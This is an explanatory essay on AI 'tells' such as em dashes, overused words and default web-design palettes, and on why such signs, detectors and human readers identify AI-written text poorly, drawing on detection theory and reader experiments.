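# Why visible signs of AI authorship in text and user interfaces mislead ordinary readers

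## What an AI "tell" is and why readers look for one

An AI tell is a visible feature of a text or user interface that people take as a sign that AI produced it. The term comes from poker, where a tell is a habit that gives away a player's hand. Two of the best-known tells in text are the verb "delve", which spread quickly through scientific abstracts after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and the em dash, the long dash that sets off part of a sentence. The usual example for web pages is a purple gradient background on a landing page, where a company introduces its product to new visitors.

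People now look for such signs in many kinds of writing. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes British politicians and journalists noticing more parliamentary speeches that open with "I rise to speak", and online daters wondering about the profiles they read. In a survey by the same institute, only a third of respondents were comfortable with AI writing the text of a news article, against 55% for help with spelling. Readers who feel that way want to know whether AI wrote what they are reading, and the wording is often their only evidence. Readers also used to take polished prose as a sign of care. The linguist Tom Juzek told the institute that people had been too quick to link quality of form with quality of content, and that "ChatGPT broke that".

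People who compile lists of tells can be more cautious than people who use them. FlowingData, a site about statistics and charts, excerpts a guide by WikiProject AI Cleanup, whose volunteers look for AI text on Wikipedia. The guide warns that text with the listed signs does not always come from AI, since models learned from human writing, and that the em dash is most useful in combination with other signs. Some writers have changed their habits anyway. Lia Erisson, the student who wrote *Why Did LLMs Steal Our Em-Dashes?* for the McGill Office for Science and Society, gave up dashes, semicolons and groups of three for fear of detectors, which estimate whether AI generated a text.

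### Where a default style comes from

Tells exist because a model has a default style, which is the wording or look it produces when the user gives no instruction about style. For the *Claude Frontend Aesthetics Benchmark*, a personal project, Anthropic's model Claude generated ten kinds of web page, including a coffee shop's landing page and a settings page, from prompts that gave no direction on colour, font or layout. Eight of the ten pages used the same font, Inter.

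The style begins with the training data. A language model writes both prose and the code for web pages by repeatedly picking a likely next word. It learns what is likely from an enormous body of existing text. For GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, that text came from web pages, digitised books and Wikipedia, according to *The Deontic Gap* (2026). Patterns that are common in the data are more likely to appear in the model's output.

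The model then goes through post-training, where it learns to answer in ways people or graders prefer. Developers first show it sample conversations to imitate. Raters then compare two answers and pick the better one, and training makes answers like the chosen ones more likely. Even a slight preference among raters for a certain word or layout can lead the model to use it far more often than people do.

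How much each stage contributes is still partly unknown. The most studied example is "delve." In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words that had surged in biomedical abstracts without an obvious reason and that ChatGPT-3.5 also overused. These words were far rarer in scientific abstracts, news text and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's output. Copying from the training data therefore seems a poor explanation, though OpenAI has not disclosed what that data was. Juzek and Ward also used two versions of Meta's Llama 2 model to measure how predictable abstracts were. Human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites were about equally predictable to the version without post-training, but the rewrites were clearly more predictable to the chat version. This points towards post-training as a cause, though it does not show that the 21 words were responsible for the difference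 in predictability.

The follow-up *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) came closer to identifying the cause. Juzek and Ward cut 9,853 abstracts in half and had two versions of Llama 3.2 continue them. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base version's text and 51.4 times in the post-trained version's. They then recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries, and asked them to choose between paired abstracts matched for length. After exclusions for inattention, 52.4% of choices went to the abstract with more of the words that seemed to become more common with post-training.

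That is a small preference. It could explain a rise as steep as that of "nuanced" only if training magnified it a great deal, which the experiment did not test. The experiment also covered only Llama models. When the wordier abstract contained "nuanced", participants chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stuck out. If so, raters who recognise a tell may start to train models not to use it.

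Similar explanations exist for whole phrases. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), an essay on the "not X, but Y" construction, traces it to the advertising copy and motivational posts that fill much of the web, and suggests that post-training may amplify it. *Not X, but When* (2026) provides some evidence of amplification. It followed the Mandarin form of the phrase through the training of models whose internals are public, and found that imitating sample answers and training on preferences both tended to make it more frequent. Such cases may have a broader cause. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), in its review of earlier work, connects post-training with less varied output and cites research that attributes this to raters' bias towards typical-sounding text.

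It is less clear why models use em dashes. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) proposes that the habit is left over from markdown, a set of plain-text formatting marks common on technical websites, where dashes of various kinds separate one unit from the next. On this account, a model picks up a latent habit from its training data, and post-training then strengthens or removes it. The direct evidence for the latent habit is thin. A base version of Llama produced four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the post-trained version produced none. Freeburg concedes that the account is hard to refute, since it can explain either a high or a low count. Other possible explanations include the share of novels and nineteenth-century books in the training data.

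### Whose style it is

Writing habits belong to a particular model version working under particular instructions, not to AI in general. Karolina Rudnicka, a linguist whom the Reuters Institute interviewed, compared texts about diabetes by ChatGPT and Google's Gemini and found them as distinct as the work of two human authors. ChatGPT wrote "glucose" where Gemini preferred "blood sugar". Freeburg's em dash counts ranged from zero in Llama models to more than ten per 1,000 words in OpenAI's GPT-4.1. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) reports that seven of 13 models overused "delve into" by more than 1,000%, while em dashes across the 13 fell to 18.4% of the baseline rate. For that group as a whole, it would have been backwards to treat em dashes as a sign of AI.

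Signs of AI authorship in web design also change between model versions. In Anthropic's guide *Prompting for frontend aesthetics*, Rajasekaran (2025) noted that Claude, without guidance, often produced simple designs with white and purple backgrounds. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* describes a later version that defaults to cream backgrounds, serif type and terracotta accents, so a reader still looking for purple would miss those pages.

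Instructions can change the style of a single model version, though not always in the way a user hopes. According to Anthropic, telling Opus 4.8 to avoid cream tends to produce some other fixed palette, whereas the model follows a concrete specification of colours and fonts precisely. Advice also goes out of date. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* includes text for reducing bullet points and bold type, but warns that Claude Fable 5.1 already formats less than earlier models, so the same text can remove structure the content needs. In Freeburg's tests, asking for plain prose without markdown cut em dashes by 98% in Claude Opus 4.6 but by only 14% in GPT-4.1.

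### Hit rate, false alarm rate and base rate

Judging how good a tell is takes three numbers. In an invented example, a landlord advertises a flat and receives 100 letters, 20 written by AI and 80 by people. The landlord has heard that em dashes are a sign of AI and looks for them. They appear in 12 of the 20 AI letters and 16 of the 80 human ones.

The hit rate is the share of AI-generated items that show the tell, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of human-made items that show it, here 16 out of 80, or 20%. The base rate is the share of AI-generated items among everything the reader sees, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. The em dash is three times as common in the AI letters, but people wrote 16 of the 28 letters that contain one. A landlord who threw out every letter with an em dash would reject more letters written by people than by AI.

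Judges, whether people or detectors, also have a hit rate (the share of AI-generated items they correctly call AI) and a false alarm rate (the share of human-made items they wrongly call AI). A landlord who considers other things besides the dash will have different rates from those of the dash alone.

None of these numbers is fixed. The guide that FlowingData quotes compares AI text with nonprofessional writing in the same genre. According to the guide, novelists use more em dashes than laypeople, so the false alarm rate would rise if the applicants for the flat were novelists. A real landlord would not know any of the three figures either, because he or she could not be sure whether a person or an AI wrote each letter.

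### Three questions that people run together

People who argue about tells often conflate three claims: that AI and human output differ on average, that software can tell them apart, and that an ordinary reader can do so from a single item. An ordinary reader here means someone with no training in detection and little experience of writing with AI. An experienced reader means someone who often uses AI for writing or has practised detection with feedback. Results for one group do not carry over to the other.

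A word can be much more common in AI text on average and still be absent from most individual texts. In the experiment with halved abstracts, post-training made "nuanced" more than 80 times as frequent, raising it to 51.4 uses per million words. At that rate, about one in a hundred 200-word abstracts contains it, so a reader with a single abstract will almost never find the word, whoever wrote the text.

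Software can use the same differences more effectively because it combines many of them. According to the McGill Office for Science and Society, detectors measure, among other things, how predictable the wording is and how much the sentence structure varies. Readers cannot calculate either by eye. So a detector's accuracy does not show that a reader can identify AI text by a dash, and texts may still be distinguishable even when readers guess badly.

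### Mixed authorship

Much writing is a mixture of human and AI work, though all three questions assume that an item is one or the other. People use "AI-generated" for a text that a model wrote from a short request, a human draft that a model edited, and a model's draft that a person reworked. These differences seem to matter to readers, judging by the gap between spelling help and whole articles in the Reuters Institute survey. They also affect which tells appear in a text. Someone reworking a model's draft can delete every em dash in a minute, while a model asked to tidy up a human draft may leave traces of AI in a text whose ideas and structure are entirely the writer's own. For example, Rudnicka found that ChatGPT and the writing tool Grammarly both remove the phrase "in order to" from drafts.

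Some researchers who study tells also use AI in their own writing. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) examines the spread of contrastive phrases in papers on natural language processing, the field concerned with language software. According to a footnote, AI helped to write some of the paper's own sections. The question of whether AI wrote that paper therefore has no yes-or-no answer, and a tell's hit rate on fully generated texts may not hold for it. People's own word choices are changing too. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues, whose work the Reuters Institute summarises, found that "delve" and similar words were becoming more common in conversational podcasts, which are unlikely to be scripted by ChatGPT.

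### What each kind of evidence can show

We can calculate how far a tell should change a reader's mind from its hit rate, its false alarm rate and the base rate, but someone has to measure those rates. Experiments with readers measure them for human judges, since the experimenter knows where each item came from. The results hold for the readers, models and kinds of text tested, but models change quickly.

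Measurements over time can show when a word became more common across millions of documents, but not which of those documents involved AI. As Juzek told the Reuters Institute, that would take an effective detector or truthful answers from the writers, and neither is guaranteed. Tests of models and detectors give researchers more control, because they can change one instruction and see which traces remain, but these tests don't show what a person would notice.

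For interfaces, counting the fonts and colours on AI-made pages gives something like a hit rate. A false alarm rate also requires a comparable set of human-made pages, which the *Claude Frontend Aesthetics Benchmark*, for example, does not include. Case reports of wrong accusations and undetected AI work show how mistakes harm the people involved, but not how common the mistakes are, because correct guesses rarely make the news and successful imitations may never be discovered.

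## What theory says a single sign can prove

The landlord's em dash was three times as common in the AI letters as in the human ones, so its likelihood ratio, the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, is 3. This ratio measures how strongly the dash points to AI. A sign with a ratio of 1 is equally common in both kinds of text, so it is not evidence for either.

A reader can convert the base rate into odds and multiply them by the ratio. With 20 AI letters and 80 human ones, the odds that a letter came from AI are 1 to 4 before the reader checks for dashes. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 3 to 4, or a 43% chance that a letter with a dash came from AI.

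### How a tell loses its value

In another invented example with a better tell, a reader looks through 1,000 product reviews, 200 of them written by AI. A certain phrase appears in 60% of the AI reviews and 10% of the human ones, so its likelihood ratio is 6. The phrase therefore appears in 120 AI reviews and 80 human ones, and a review that contains it has a 60% chance of coming from AI.

Newer models then use the phrase less, and the hit rate falls to 20%. The phrase now appears in 40 AI reviews and still in 80 human ones, so the chance that a review containing it is AI-written drops to 33%. Later, people pick up the phrase from what they read, and the false alarm rate rises to 15%. The phrase then appears in 40 AI reviews and 120 human ones, so the chance falls to 25%, compared with the 20% the reader would have estimated without looking for the phrase.

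| Stage of the invented example | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance of AI if the phrase is present | Chance of AI if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 60% | 10% | 6 | 60% | 10% |
| Newer models use it less | 20% | 10% | 2 | 33% | 18% |
| People adopt it too | 20% | 15% | 1.3 | 25% | 19% |

The last column matters to readers who assume a text without tells is human. At first, the phrase's absence halved the chance that a review was AI-written, from 20% to 10%. By the end, it lowered the chance by only one percentage point, because most AI reviews lacked the phrase too. A reader who learned the tell early and never found out which guesses were wrong could easily miss the change.

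The example assumes a base rate of 20%, but real base rates vary. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of the web pages open to automated collection in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share was 11.6% on the sites with the best connections to other sites and 27.5% on those with the weakest. If a tell had a ratio of 6 on both groups, a page showing it would have a 44% chance of containing AI text on the best-connected sites and a 69% chance on the weakest-connected ones.

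The rarer AI text is, the stronger the evidence needed to identify it. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines a detector with a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Its flags are correct 95% of the time if half of all essays come from AI, but only about 16% of the time if 1% do. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) works out how strong a test has to be at each base rate. The paper is about predicting violence, but its formula applies to any yes-or-no test. At a base rate of 1%, a test's hit rate must be at least 99 times its false alarm rate (a likelihood ratio of 99) for at least half its flags to be correct.

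At the reviews' base rate of 20%, a reader who wanted to be 90% sure that a review was AI-written would need a phrase 36 times as common in AI reviews as in human ones. A phrase found in 60% of AI reviews would meet that standard only if fewer than 1.7% of human reviews contained it. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026), a paper on academic publishing, therefore recommends that reports using this kind of reasoning state how common they assume the violation is.

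A rising base rate can also hide a tell's decline. If AI wrote 40% of the reviews at the last stage of the example, a review with the phrase would have a 47% chance of coming from AI, only seven points higher than a review picked at random.

### Why several tells cannot simply be multiplied

A reader who spots a second tell can multiply again if the two phrases occur independently within AI reviews and also within human ones. Among the AI reviews, for example, those with the first phrase would have to be no more likely than the rest to contain the second. If this holds and each phrase has a likelihood ratio of 6, their product is 36, and a review with both would have a 90% chance of coming from AI.

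Tells can easily fail that condition, because one cause can produce several of them. A request for upbeat marketing copy may lead an AI to use both phrases in a review, and an advertising copywriter may use both out of habit. Suppose that 96 of the 120 AI reviews with the first phrase also contain the second, as do 40 of the 80 human reviews with the first. Finding the second phrase then multiplies the odds by only 1.6, which raises the chance that AI wrote the review from 60% to 71%, well short of 90%. If the phrases always appeared together, finding the second would not change the chance at all.

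Doctors face the same problem when they combine tests. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when one test depends positively on another, the second detects more of the infected people who tested positive on the first, so a second positive is less surprising. *Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy using Bayesian latent class analysis* warns that using the formula for independent tests on dependent ones "will lead to incorrect inferences".

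Visokay and colleagues measured this kind of dependence between two AI detectors: Binoculars, which scores how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, and an open version of Pangram, which was trained on labelled examples. They ran both on 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, which they assumed people had written. The detectors' flags overlapped on 5,278 pages. Independent errors would have overlapped on about 5,422, so multiplying the two false alarm rates would have closely estimated how often both detectors were wrong.

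It would have worked badly for two detectors from the same company. The commercial Pangram 4 missed 36% of the AI texts the open version missed, but only 4% of those the open version caught. The researchers left Pangram 4 out of their estimate because including it "would count the same evidence twice".

The evidence on visible signs is less direct. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) found that em dashes and eight words associated with AI became more common in medical preprints over the same period. This is consistent with a shared cause, but it doesn't show how often the signs occur together in a single AI-written paper or a single human-written one.

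Dependence can also make two tells stronger evidence together than the product suggests, as when many people use one of two phrases but hardly anyone uses both. Either way, a reader needs the hit rate and false alarm rate of the combination. Software can estimate these from thousands of labelled examples, but someone with a list of tells usually has to guess.

### The limit on any detector

Even software that used every feature of a text would be limited in how reliably it could detect AI writing. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a limit from the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text. Schnell explains TV with two imaginary lotteries, one that draws human texts and one that draws AI texts. Every possible text has some probability in each lottery, and TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between those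 probabilities. It is 0 if the lotteries are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) gives an equivalent definition of TV as the largest gap between the two lotteries in the probability of any set of texts. The texts that contain a particular tell form such a set, so a tell's hit rate can exceed its false alarm rate by at most TV. The phrase with rates of 60% and 10% could exist only where TV is at least 0.5. The same limit applies to human judges, although only experiments can show how close they come to it.

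Sadasivan and colleagues expressed their limit in terms of AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector gives each text a score and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more AI texts but also flags more human ones. The curve plots the share of AI texts flagged against the share of human texts flagged as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen AI text above a randomly chosen human one, with ties counting as half. The area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

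At every threshold, the hit rate is at most the false alarm rate plus TV, and it cannot exceed 100%. The best imaginable curve therefore starts at a height of TV, climbs in a straight line to 100% and stays there. The area it leaves out is a triangle of size (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting that from 1 gives the bound:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For a TV of 0.2, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68. For a TV of 0.6, it is 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.18, or 0.92. A real detector may fall well below these ceilings. Even a high ceiling may be too low for serious accusations. Sadasivan and colleagues calculate that catching 90% of AI text with a false alarm rate of 1% requires a TV of at least 0.89.

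A single tell can be strong evidence even when the TV is low. With a TV of 0.2, a tell could appear in 21% of AI texts and 1% of human ones, a likelihood ratio of 21, but it would still be absent from 79% of the AI texts. A more extreme example is a chatbot's stock refusal left in an essay by mistake, which would be very strong evidence but would appear in few AI texts. Even then, as Schnell points out, certainty would require that no person could have written the text, and a person might quote a refusal as a joke.

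The bound is a mathematical result that holds for any two sources of text. The prediction that detection will become harder also depends on the assumption that more advanced models lower TV. To test this assumption, Sadasivan and colleagues trained small networks on artificial sequences of three tokens (words or parts of words). They also compared four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, with the kind of web text it had learned from. In both tests, larger models came closer to the original.

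The GPT-2 calculation is weak evidence about today's chatbots. To keep it manageable, the researchers sorted the whole vocabulary into five groups, which could hide the overuse of a single word such as "delve". GPT-2 also learned only to imitate web text, without the post-training that appears to give chatbots much of their default style. A more capable model could write better and still be easy to recognise. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) argues that detection falls to chance as AI text approaches human text, but this too depends on the two converging.

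### What many texts can show

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound for a single text but consider a judge who has many. Their example is a Twitter account that belongs either to a person or to a bot. If TV is above zero, the bot produces texts in some set more often than the person does. A judge can count how many of the account's posts fall into that set and, with enough posts, tell which source is more likely.

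Suppose a tell appears in 60% of a bot's posts and 40% of a person's. A judge who relies on one post will be right 60% of the time. A judge who answers "bot" if most of an account's posts show the tell will be right about 85% of the time with 25 posts and about 98% of the time with 101. A tell too weak to justify an accusation over one post can therefore identify a bot account over many posts, provided that the posts are independent and the two rates are known.

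The number of texts needed grows with the inverse square of TV, so halving the difference between human and AI text quadruples the number. At a TV of 0.2, the formula in Chakraborty and colleagues requires about 75 independent texts to raise the AUROC ceiling from 0.68 to 0.9. At a TV of 0.1, reaching 0.9 takes about 300. In their tests of existing detectors on news and encyclopaedia passages, AUROC rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as the passages became longer.

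Schnell explains why the two results are compatible. Sadasivan and colleagues put a limit on what a judge can learn from one observation, while Chakraborty and colleagues show how evidence accumulates over many observations from the same source. Both papers treat human and AI writing as two fixed, known distributions. But models change and people adapt to them, so a large collection gathered over several years may mix posts from before and after a tell stopped being useful.

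Independent samples are also hard to get. The sentences of one essay share a topic, a writer and perhaps a prompt, so 50 sentences provide less evidence than 50 separate samples would. In a second theorem by Chakraborty and colleagues, the required number grows with the dependence between sentences. The number also grows if parts of an AI text read as human, according to *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026). Web pages may be harder still, since a single component library can determine many of a page's visible design choices.

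In a simulation in *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) found that dependence between tokens made 200 tokens only as informative as about 108 independent ones. They then tested three real detectors, setting a separate threshold for each text length to give a false alarm rate of about 5%. The best detector, Binoculars, caught 10.5% of 10-token AI passages and 59% of 200-token ones. When they instead applied the 200-token threshold to 10-token passages, Binoculars wrongly flagged 29% of the human passages.

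### When the writer's style is unknown

Students write differently, and a teacher with one essay usually does not know how that particular student writes. Garland finds this further difficulty missing from both 2023 papers. A detector may separate AI text from the average student's work and still fail for students whose own style is close to AI output.

In Garland's illustration, 10% of students write within a TV of 0.05 of AI text. A detector that catches 80% of AI essays must wrongly flag at least 75% of those students' own essays on average, because the two rates can differ by at most five percentage points. Even if it flagged no one else, its overall false alarm rate would be at least 7.5%, or 750 out of 10,000 students who had all written their own essays. If a university instead required a false alarm rate below 1% for every student, and the student whose writing was closest to AI text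 had a TV of 0.05, the detector could catch at most 6% of AI essays.

Nobody has measured these distances for real students, and Garland presents the figures only as an illustration. The argument doesn't depend on AI models improving, and better software cannot remove the overlap. More evidence about the writer can help. A teacher can compare an essay with the student's earlier work or, as Schnell suggests, ask the student to defend the essay's argument or apply it to a new example. Someone reading an anonymous review can rarely do any of this.

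## Experiments with ordinary readers of prose

Detection experiments also usually test readers who have only the text to go on. Researchers collect texts that people wrote, have a model produce comparable ones, and ask participants which are which. If half the texts come from AI, guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%.

### Shared cues that misled readers

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022), an early paper that many later studies cite, reports six experiments with 4,600 people, using models older than ChatGPT. In the three main experiments, participants read short self-descriptions for Airbnb hosts, users of the dating site OkCupid and freelancers looking for work. Real people had written half of the texts, and versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 trained further on thousands of real profiles had generated the rest. Participants identified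 the source correctly only 50% to 52% of the time. Offering some readers of dating profiles a bonus for accuracy made no difference, nor did telling some readers of freelancers' profiles after each answer whether they had been right.

Participants agreed with one another slightly more often than chance would produce, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.07 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. The agreement was weak, but since they agreed without being accurate, they probably shared some cues that don't work.

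To find those cues, the researchers asked participants to explain one of their judgments. Content came up in 40% of the explanations, grammar in 28% and tone in 24%. Many people took warmth and details about family or life experience as signs of a human author. Some attributed grammatical errors to a poor AI, while others attributed them to human carelessness. Since people often misjudge their own reasoning, Jakesch and colleagues also measured about 180 features of the texts and had 1,300 other people mark which texts seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. They then fitted two statistical models, one to predict which texts participants suspected were written by AI and one to predict which texts actually were.

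The table compares the results for eight features. An odds ratio above 1 means that texts with more of the feature were more likely to arouse suspicion or, in the last column, to come from AI.

| Feature of the text | Odds ratio for readers suspecting AI | Odds ratio for AI having written it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Repetition | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| Grammatical errors | 1.05 | 0.85 |
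| Rare word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | 0.99 (not significant) |
| Family words | 0.91 | 1.01 (not significant) |

Readers correctly treated nonsense and repetition as signs of AI. They also suspected AI when a text contained errors, rare word pairs or long words, although all three were signs of a human author. They took contractions as a sign of human writing, when in fact they were a sign of AI. First-person pronouns and family words also made readers think a person had written the text, but did not indicate who had written it. Calling a text AI whenever at least a third of the people who labelled it found it nonsensical or repetitive gave the right answer 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for participants asked directly whether AI had written it.

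These cues may not carry over to today's chatbots. Models trained to imitate dating profiles probably had little of the default style that produces "delve", so long words could easily be a sign of human writing in these texts and of AI writing elsewhere. But readers have kept some of the same reasoning. In *A moral Turing test*, participants also relied on first-person wording when they tried to tell people's moral judgments from a language model's. They did better than chance even after the researchers had reworked the model's answers to sound more human.

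Readers' mistakes are predictable, which makes them easy to exploit. In their last three experiments, Jakesch and colleagues generated many new profiles and used software trained on the earlier participants' answers to pick out the fifth that readers were most likely to take for human. New participants judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of profiles written by people and 51.6% of ordinary AI profiles. Jakesch and colleagues call such text "more human than human". The underlying models had not changed, so the gain came entirely from choosing profiles that matched what readers expected of a person.

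### Accuracy since ChatGPT

Other early work also found that readers performed close to chance. *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2023) reports that participants in every country it covered rated AI samples as more likely to be human than machine-made. More recent studies of text disagree about whether ordinary readers have a slight ability to detect AI or none.

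The best recent evidence that readers can tell AI text from human text slightly better than chance comes from Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*. They had 214 participants judge 500 texts in ten genres, half written by people and half by language models. After removing poor-quality responses, they analysed 7,943 judgments and found an accuracy of about 59%. Participants leaned slightly towards calling texts human. They found factual and highly structured formats easier to judge than more complex genres, and some models easier to recognise than others.

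Participants in that study could also choose from a list of reasons for each answer. They tended to associate monotony and a lack of coherence with AI, but the reasons had very little effect on accuracy, so being able to name a sign of AI from that list did not make a reader much more likely to be right. Practice without training improved accuracy by only 0.1% to 0.2% over the task.

Two automated detectors reached 88% accuracy on the same kind of material. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, the readers' 59% accuracy means that their hit rate was 18 percentage points above their false alarm rate. For the detectors, the gap was 76 points. The texts evidently differed a great deal, and the readers picked up only a small part of the difference.

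*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports 2,318 judgments of news fragments by 1,054 people. On the researchers' website, JudgeGPT, participants rated fragments on a sliding scale from certainly machine to certainly human. The fragments came from news outlets, misinformation databases and six models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o. Average ratings for human and AI text did not differ significantly, and text from all six models scored close to the middle of the scale.

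This evidence is weaker than it looks because about 98% of the fragments came from AI. If the judgments were split in the same proportion, only about 46 concerned human writing, too few to detect a modest difference reliably. The reported numbers also conflict. Loth and colleagues state that each of the 1,054 participants rated at least five fragments, but that would make at least 5,270 judgments, more than the total reported. The similar scores for the six models are more informative than the comparison with human text, since the study was designed mainly to compare models.

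Teachers seem to be only slightly better than other readers at recognising AI text in student writing. Fiedler and Döpke (2025), in *Do humans identify AI-generated text better than machines?*, gave 63 lecturers at a German university of applied sciences excerpts of 200 to 300 words modelled on theses and other academic writing. The lecturers recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones. In *DEDICAITE*, another study of academic readers, participants recognised 58% of the AI texts and 72% of the human ones.

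Fewer than 20% of the lecturers in the German study recognised AI text written at a professional rather than a student level, a lower rate than the study's average. The lecturers wrongly called 36% of human texts AI, so they were less suspicious of expert-sounding AI prose than of human writing in general. They may have expected AI to write badly, or taken command of the subject as proof of a human author. Either way, looking for clumsy writing would not have helped them identify the kind of text that a skilled user of AI is likely to submit.

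### What a count of studies can hide

In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026 that covered text, images and voices. Only two of the 24 estimates for text were clearly above chance. One came from a study in which 576 Hungarian readers correctly identified the authorship of 66% of narrative texts. Ramos concludes that people do not, on average, detect AI content reliably better than chance.

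That count may understate how well readers do. Ramos calculated the uncertainty of each estimate from the number of raters, not the number of judgments, and many of the studies had few raters. A study with eight raters could have an average accuracy of 75% and still not count as clearly above chance. In one study, two people who assess applications to a physical therapy course were 97% and 99% accurate on personal statements, but two people are too few to show how well people in general would do. Across the studies of application statements and academic writing, the average accuracy weighted by sample size was 58%, almost the same as in *TURING*.

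Some large samples do show near-chance results. Ramos lists a study in which 565 participants could barely tell social media bots from people, and another in which 151 consumers were right about restaurant reviews 53.2% of the time. Accuracy also depends on what raters can see. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, 647 raters compared human and AI decisions in economic games. They were mostly at chance when they saw only the decisions, but beat chance in every game except one when they could also read a written justification.

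Together, the studies suggest that ordinary readers recognize AI text slightly better than they would by guessing, by an amount that depends on the text. A few extra correct answers in every hundred would show up in a large experiment but would do little to help someone decide whether a particular essay came from AI.

### Confidence and accuracy

Poor accuracy would do less harm if people knew when they were guessing. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, with 254 native speakers of Czech, most of them university-educated and in their twenties. GPT-4o was given the openings of human texts from many genres and continued each one. Participants saw 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words, one from the original text and one from the model's continuation. For each pair, they chose the passage they thought was human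 and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

About half the participants learned after each pair whether they were right. The others saw their results only at the end, and they chose correctly 55.4% of the time. In this group, each extra point on the confidence scale was associated with about 13% lower odds of a correct answer, after adjusting for other factors. At the highest level of confidence, their accuracy fell below 50%, which is worse than chance.

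A mistaken rule can produce this pattern, because people will feel sure of their answer when a passage clearly fits their idea of AI writing. Participants without feedback seemed to expect AI text to be formal, static and tightly connected, and to treat easy reading as a sign of human writing. Their odds of being right were almost eight times as high when they found the human passage easier to read as when they found the AI one easier. A few participants were wrong so consistently that Milička and colleagues suspect they followed a fundamentally flawed strategy.

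Participants who received feedback were right 65.1% of the time and improved over time. Their average confidence was about the same as the other group's (4.2 against 4.3), but they had learned when to be confident, and their most confident answers were much more accurate. How often participants used AI made no measurable difference in either group, although people who frequently use AI for writing were highly accurate in other experiments.

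It is unclear why feedback helped here but not in the earlier study of freelancers' profiles. Comparing two passages side by side may make differences easier to notice. GPT-4o may also have left more consistent traces than models trained to copy real profiles, which readers could learn to recognize.

Teachers, like students in experiments, can be overconfident. *Do teachers spot AI?* (2024) tested 89 novice and 200 experienced teachers on student essays, and Milička and colleagues describe both groups as rather overconfident. If a teacher has never checked whether past suspicions were correct, the teacher's certainty should add little to the case against a student.

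In the JudgeGPT experiment, however, people who rated themselves as more familiar with fake news also judged the source of a text more accurately, with a correlation of 0.35. This may reflect a general tendency to be suspicious, since a participant who called every fragment machine-made would have been right about 98% of the time. The same tendency would produce many false alarms on a mostly human-written collection.

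### When nobody mentions AI

All these participants knew they were looking for AI. People reading their email are not usually told to do so, and in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) tested whether readers become suspicious anyway. In November 2024 they asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving a message from someone called Alex. The message was a friend's thank-you note, a nanny's application, a cover letter or a colleague's feedback on a project. ChatGPT had generated every message, with light editing for length.

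The researchers varied only what they told participants about Alex's use of AI. They told one group that Alex had written the message without AI, another that a chatbot had written all of it, and a third that either was possible. They told the fourth group nothing about AI. All participants then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and intelligence, and the researchers combined these ratings into a single score with an average of zero.

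Readers gave Alex a score of 0.39 when told that Alex had written the messages and −0.94 when told that Alex had used AI. They clearly minded AI use, so suspecting it should have lowered the score. But readers who were told nothing about authorship gave Alex 0.43, which is statistically indistinguishable from the score for a human author, so any signs of AI use in the messages did not damage Alex's reputation.

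The group that knew AI was a possibility gave a score of 0.13. Zhu and Molnar treat this as a weighted average of the two certain cases and solve for the weight:

(0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94) ≈ 0.19

On that reading, participants behaved as if there were about a 19% chance that AI had written the message. For the group that was told nothing, the same formula gives no suspicion, and the upper end of the margin of error is only about 6%. By comparison, 46% of the participants said they had used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the past two weeks.

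These percentages are indirect estimates. Zhu and Molnar did not ask participants whether they suspected AI, since asking could have put the idea in their heads. Some participants might have suspected AI but given Alex the benefit of the doubt, because wrongly accusing a friend seems worse than being fooled. The formula would then understate suspicion, though those doubts would still not have changed how participants judged the sender.

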